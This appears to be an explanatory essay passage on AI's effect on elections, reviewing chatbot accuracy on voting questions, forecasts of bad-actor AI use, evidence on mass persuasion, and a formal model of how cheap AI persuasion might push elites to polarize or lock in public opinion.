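An AI assistant can answer as soon as someone hears a rumor, if they think to ask. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who asked chatbots when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. For most of these questions, the answers were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. Mark Krass tested six chatbots and found them promising at rejecting conspiracy theories about elections.

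Those results would be poor for an election office, although they are good for a product that nobody designed as a defense against propaganda. If 20 million people each asked one question about how to vote, between 1 million and 1.6 million would get a wrong answer. Only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Bode and Groome also report that election officials often lack the access, skills and time to use these tools.

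Barnes feared that manipulative chatbots would win people's trust before truthful assistants did. The 2026 figures suggest that most Americans have not given any chatbot that kind of trust, at least about elections, so truthful assistants may still have time to earn it first.

### Two forecasts and what happened

In 2023 the physicist Neil Johnson, who had mapped the vaccine debate on Facebook, and two colleagues predicted that "bad actors" would be using AI almost daily by early 2024. Johnson, Sear and Illari (2023), in *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields*, had no data on AI misuse, so they borrowed a pattern from cyberattacks and from algorithms that attack electronic markets. In both, the time between successive attacks shrinks as the attackers gain experience:

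Time before the next attack = time before the first ÷ n^β

Here n counts the attacks and β measures how fast the attackers improve. If the first gap is 100 days and β is 1, the tenth gap is 10 days and the hundredth is one day. The team started from 100 days because that was roughly the time between ChatGPT's launch and the next wave of similar models.

Johnson and colleagues' forecast of daily AI use by bad actors was probably too early by their own definition of bad actors, which was online communities where at least two of the latest 20 posts contained hate speech or extreme nationalism. No one has published a count of how often such communities used AI, but Baele still described extremists' use as sporadic more than a year after the predicted date. If any propagandist counts as a bad actor, the forecast came true early, because the Russian site DC Weekly switched to AI-written articles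 in September 2023 and published them every day. That test is easy to pass, since it would have been surprising if no propagandist anywhere had used AI on a typical day in 2024.

They also expected basic models to dominate, because anyone could run them on a laptop and they had no filters to refuse requests. Most of the operations that investigators have caught used ChatGPT or other commercial products. This is weak evidence against the prediction, since private users of open-weight models are much harder to catch.

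The same paper compares two defenses against hostile communities, which are containing them by breaking the links between them and removing them altogether. In its model, containment works if the defenders are even slightly stronger than their opponents, but very large hostile clusters can still form until the defenders are about 2.4 times as strong. Removal can become slower as the defenders get stronger, because they break the network into pieces too small to notice.

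Johnson's team measured each side's strength by its number of communities. On the team's 2019 map, the pro-vaccine side would have needed about 765 pages to reach the 2.4 threshold, roughly six times as many as it had. Counting pages is a crude measure because pro-vaccine pages had far more followers on average, but the result suggests that a health agency with one excellent chatbot might do less good than several hundred local groups with ordinary ones.

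Simon and Altay forecast nearly the opposite. They argued that AI had mattered little in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and gave reasons to expect the same in future. The most important was that voters already see more political messages than they can take in, and most rely on a few sources they know. People who consume a lot of false stories usually go looking for them, and the internet had plenty before AI.

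Simon and Altay also thought mass persuasion is very hard by any method. They cited a review of 40 field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on votes in American general elections was zero. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

Simon and Altay conceded that cheap, high-quality fakes probably help people who spread false stories more than they help news organizations, which have reputations to protect and can already pay for good production. A tool can benefit the fringe more in proportion, even if the mainstream gets more from it in total. Simon and Altay didn't think this would change many elections, because crude fakes already satisfy the people who want them.

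In 2024, the Alan Turing Institute also found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. But researchers knew little about how campaigns were using AI, particularly in local races, where some people expected it to matter more. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* says one group had to build its own archive of AI campaign material because the debate had focused on the most harmful deepfakes.

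Later evidence weakens one part of Simon and Altay's case. In 2025 they wrote, reasonably at the time, that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. A year later, AI beat champion debaters by a wide margin. Campaigns have also begun using AI to hold conversations with voters, which few did in 2024. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that campaigns were trying AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

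Simon and Altay's argument about attention has held up much better. Javaid reported that the AI ads in the midterms didn't sway voters. The debaters did lose, but their audience was paid to stay in the conversation. If campaigns find a way to hold voters' attention for ten minutes without paying them, Simon and Altay's conclusion will need revising.

### Why a mainstream lead may not be a defensive one

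Most of the arguments so far treat the mainstream as the defender. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) instead starts from the possibility that people in power shape public opinion. He uses a mathematical model to examine what they would want the public to think if AI made persuasion cheap.

In the model, a ruling elite chooses between two policies and needs a majority to carry out its choice. Which policy it prefers depends on events outside its control and may change next year. The elite can pay to change people's minds, but larger shifts cost disproportionately more, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10. Kunievsky doesn't specify whether the elite is benevolent or selfish, or whether it persuades with facts or lies.

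A single elite does best by keeping the public evenly divided. Suppose 80% of people support a policy that the elite wants today but may have to reverse next year. Reversing it would mean changing the minds of 30% of the public. If opinion were evenly split, the elite could get a majority for either policy by persuading almost nobody. So whenever changing opinion is worth the cost, the elite moves the public toward an even split, and it does so faster when persuasion is cheaper. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull", though in his model "polarized" means only that the two sides are equal in size, not that they are hostile to each other.

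When two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, and only the one in office can influence opinion, an evenly divided public becomes risky for that elite because its rival can later shift opinion back just as easily. The elite in power may instead prefer to build a majority so large that the rival won't find it worth the effort to overturn, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock".

A two-period version of the model with invented numbers illustrates how cheaper AI affects such a majority. In this example, getting its way is worth 1 to the rival, and moving a share x of the public costs a multiple of x².

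| Cost of moving a share x | Most the rival would pay to move | Majority that is safe from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 40x² | 16 points | 66% |
| 10x² | 32 points | 82% |
| 3x² | The whole 50 points | None |

When persuasion is expensive, an elite can protect its policy with a two-thirds majority. As the cost falls, it needs a larger majority, and eventually even unanimous public support isn't enough. Kunievsky found a similar pattern in simulations of a longer contest. The elites often left a united public alone when persuasion was expensive, but when it was cheap, neither could keep the other out and both pushed opinion toward an even split. At intermediate costs, competition could make the public either more united or more divided.

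The model leaves out much of real politics. The public's resistance to persuasion is represented only by the cost of persuading it, and no newspapers or fringe groups compete with the elites. Opinion also stays where the last elite left it (k = 1 in the retention model). Since measured persuasion effects fade, a real elite would have to keep paying for persuasion to hold its majority, and a semi-lock might fail before the rival took office.

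Still, in the model an elite gains from correcting a false belief only if the correction helps produce the majority it wants. This leaves a gap in the optimistic argument, because a government with the best persuasion tools could use all of them to make its own decisions easier and leave its citizens no better protected against manipulation. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure, that government would be an attacker with more resources.

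One way to tell a defensive lead from an offensive one is to check whether the defenses also work against the people who fund them. Kunst and colleagues want platforms to give outside researchers access to their data, which could expose a governing party's coordinated posts as easily as a foreign state's. A detection system that only the government can run would protect the public from manipulation by others, but not by the government itself.
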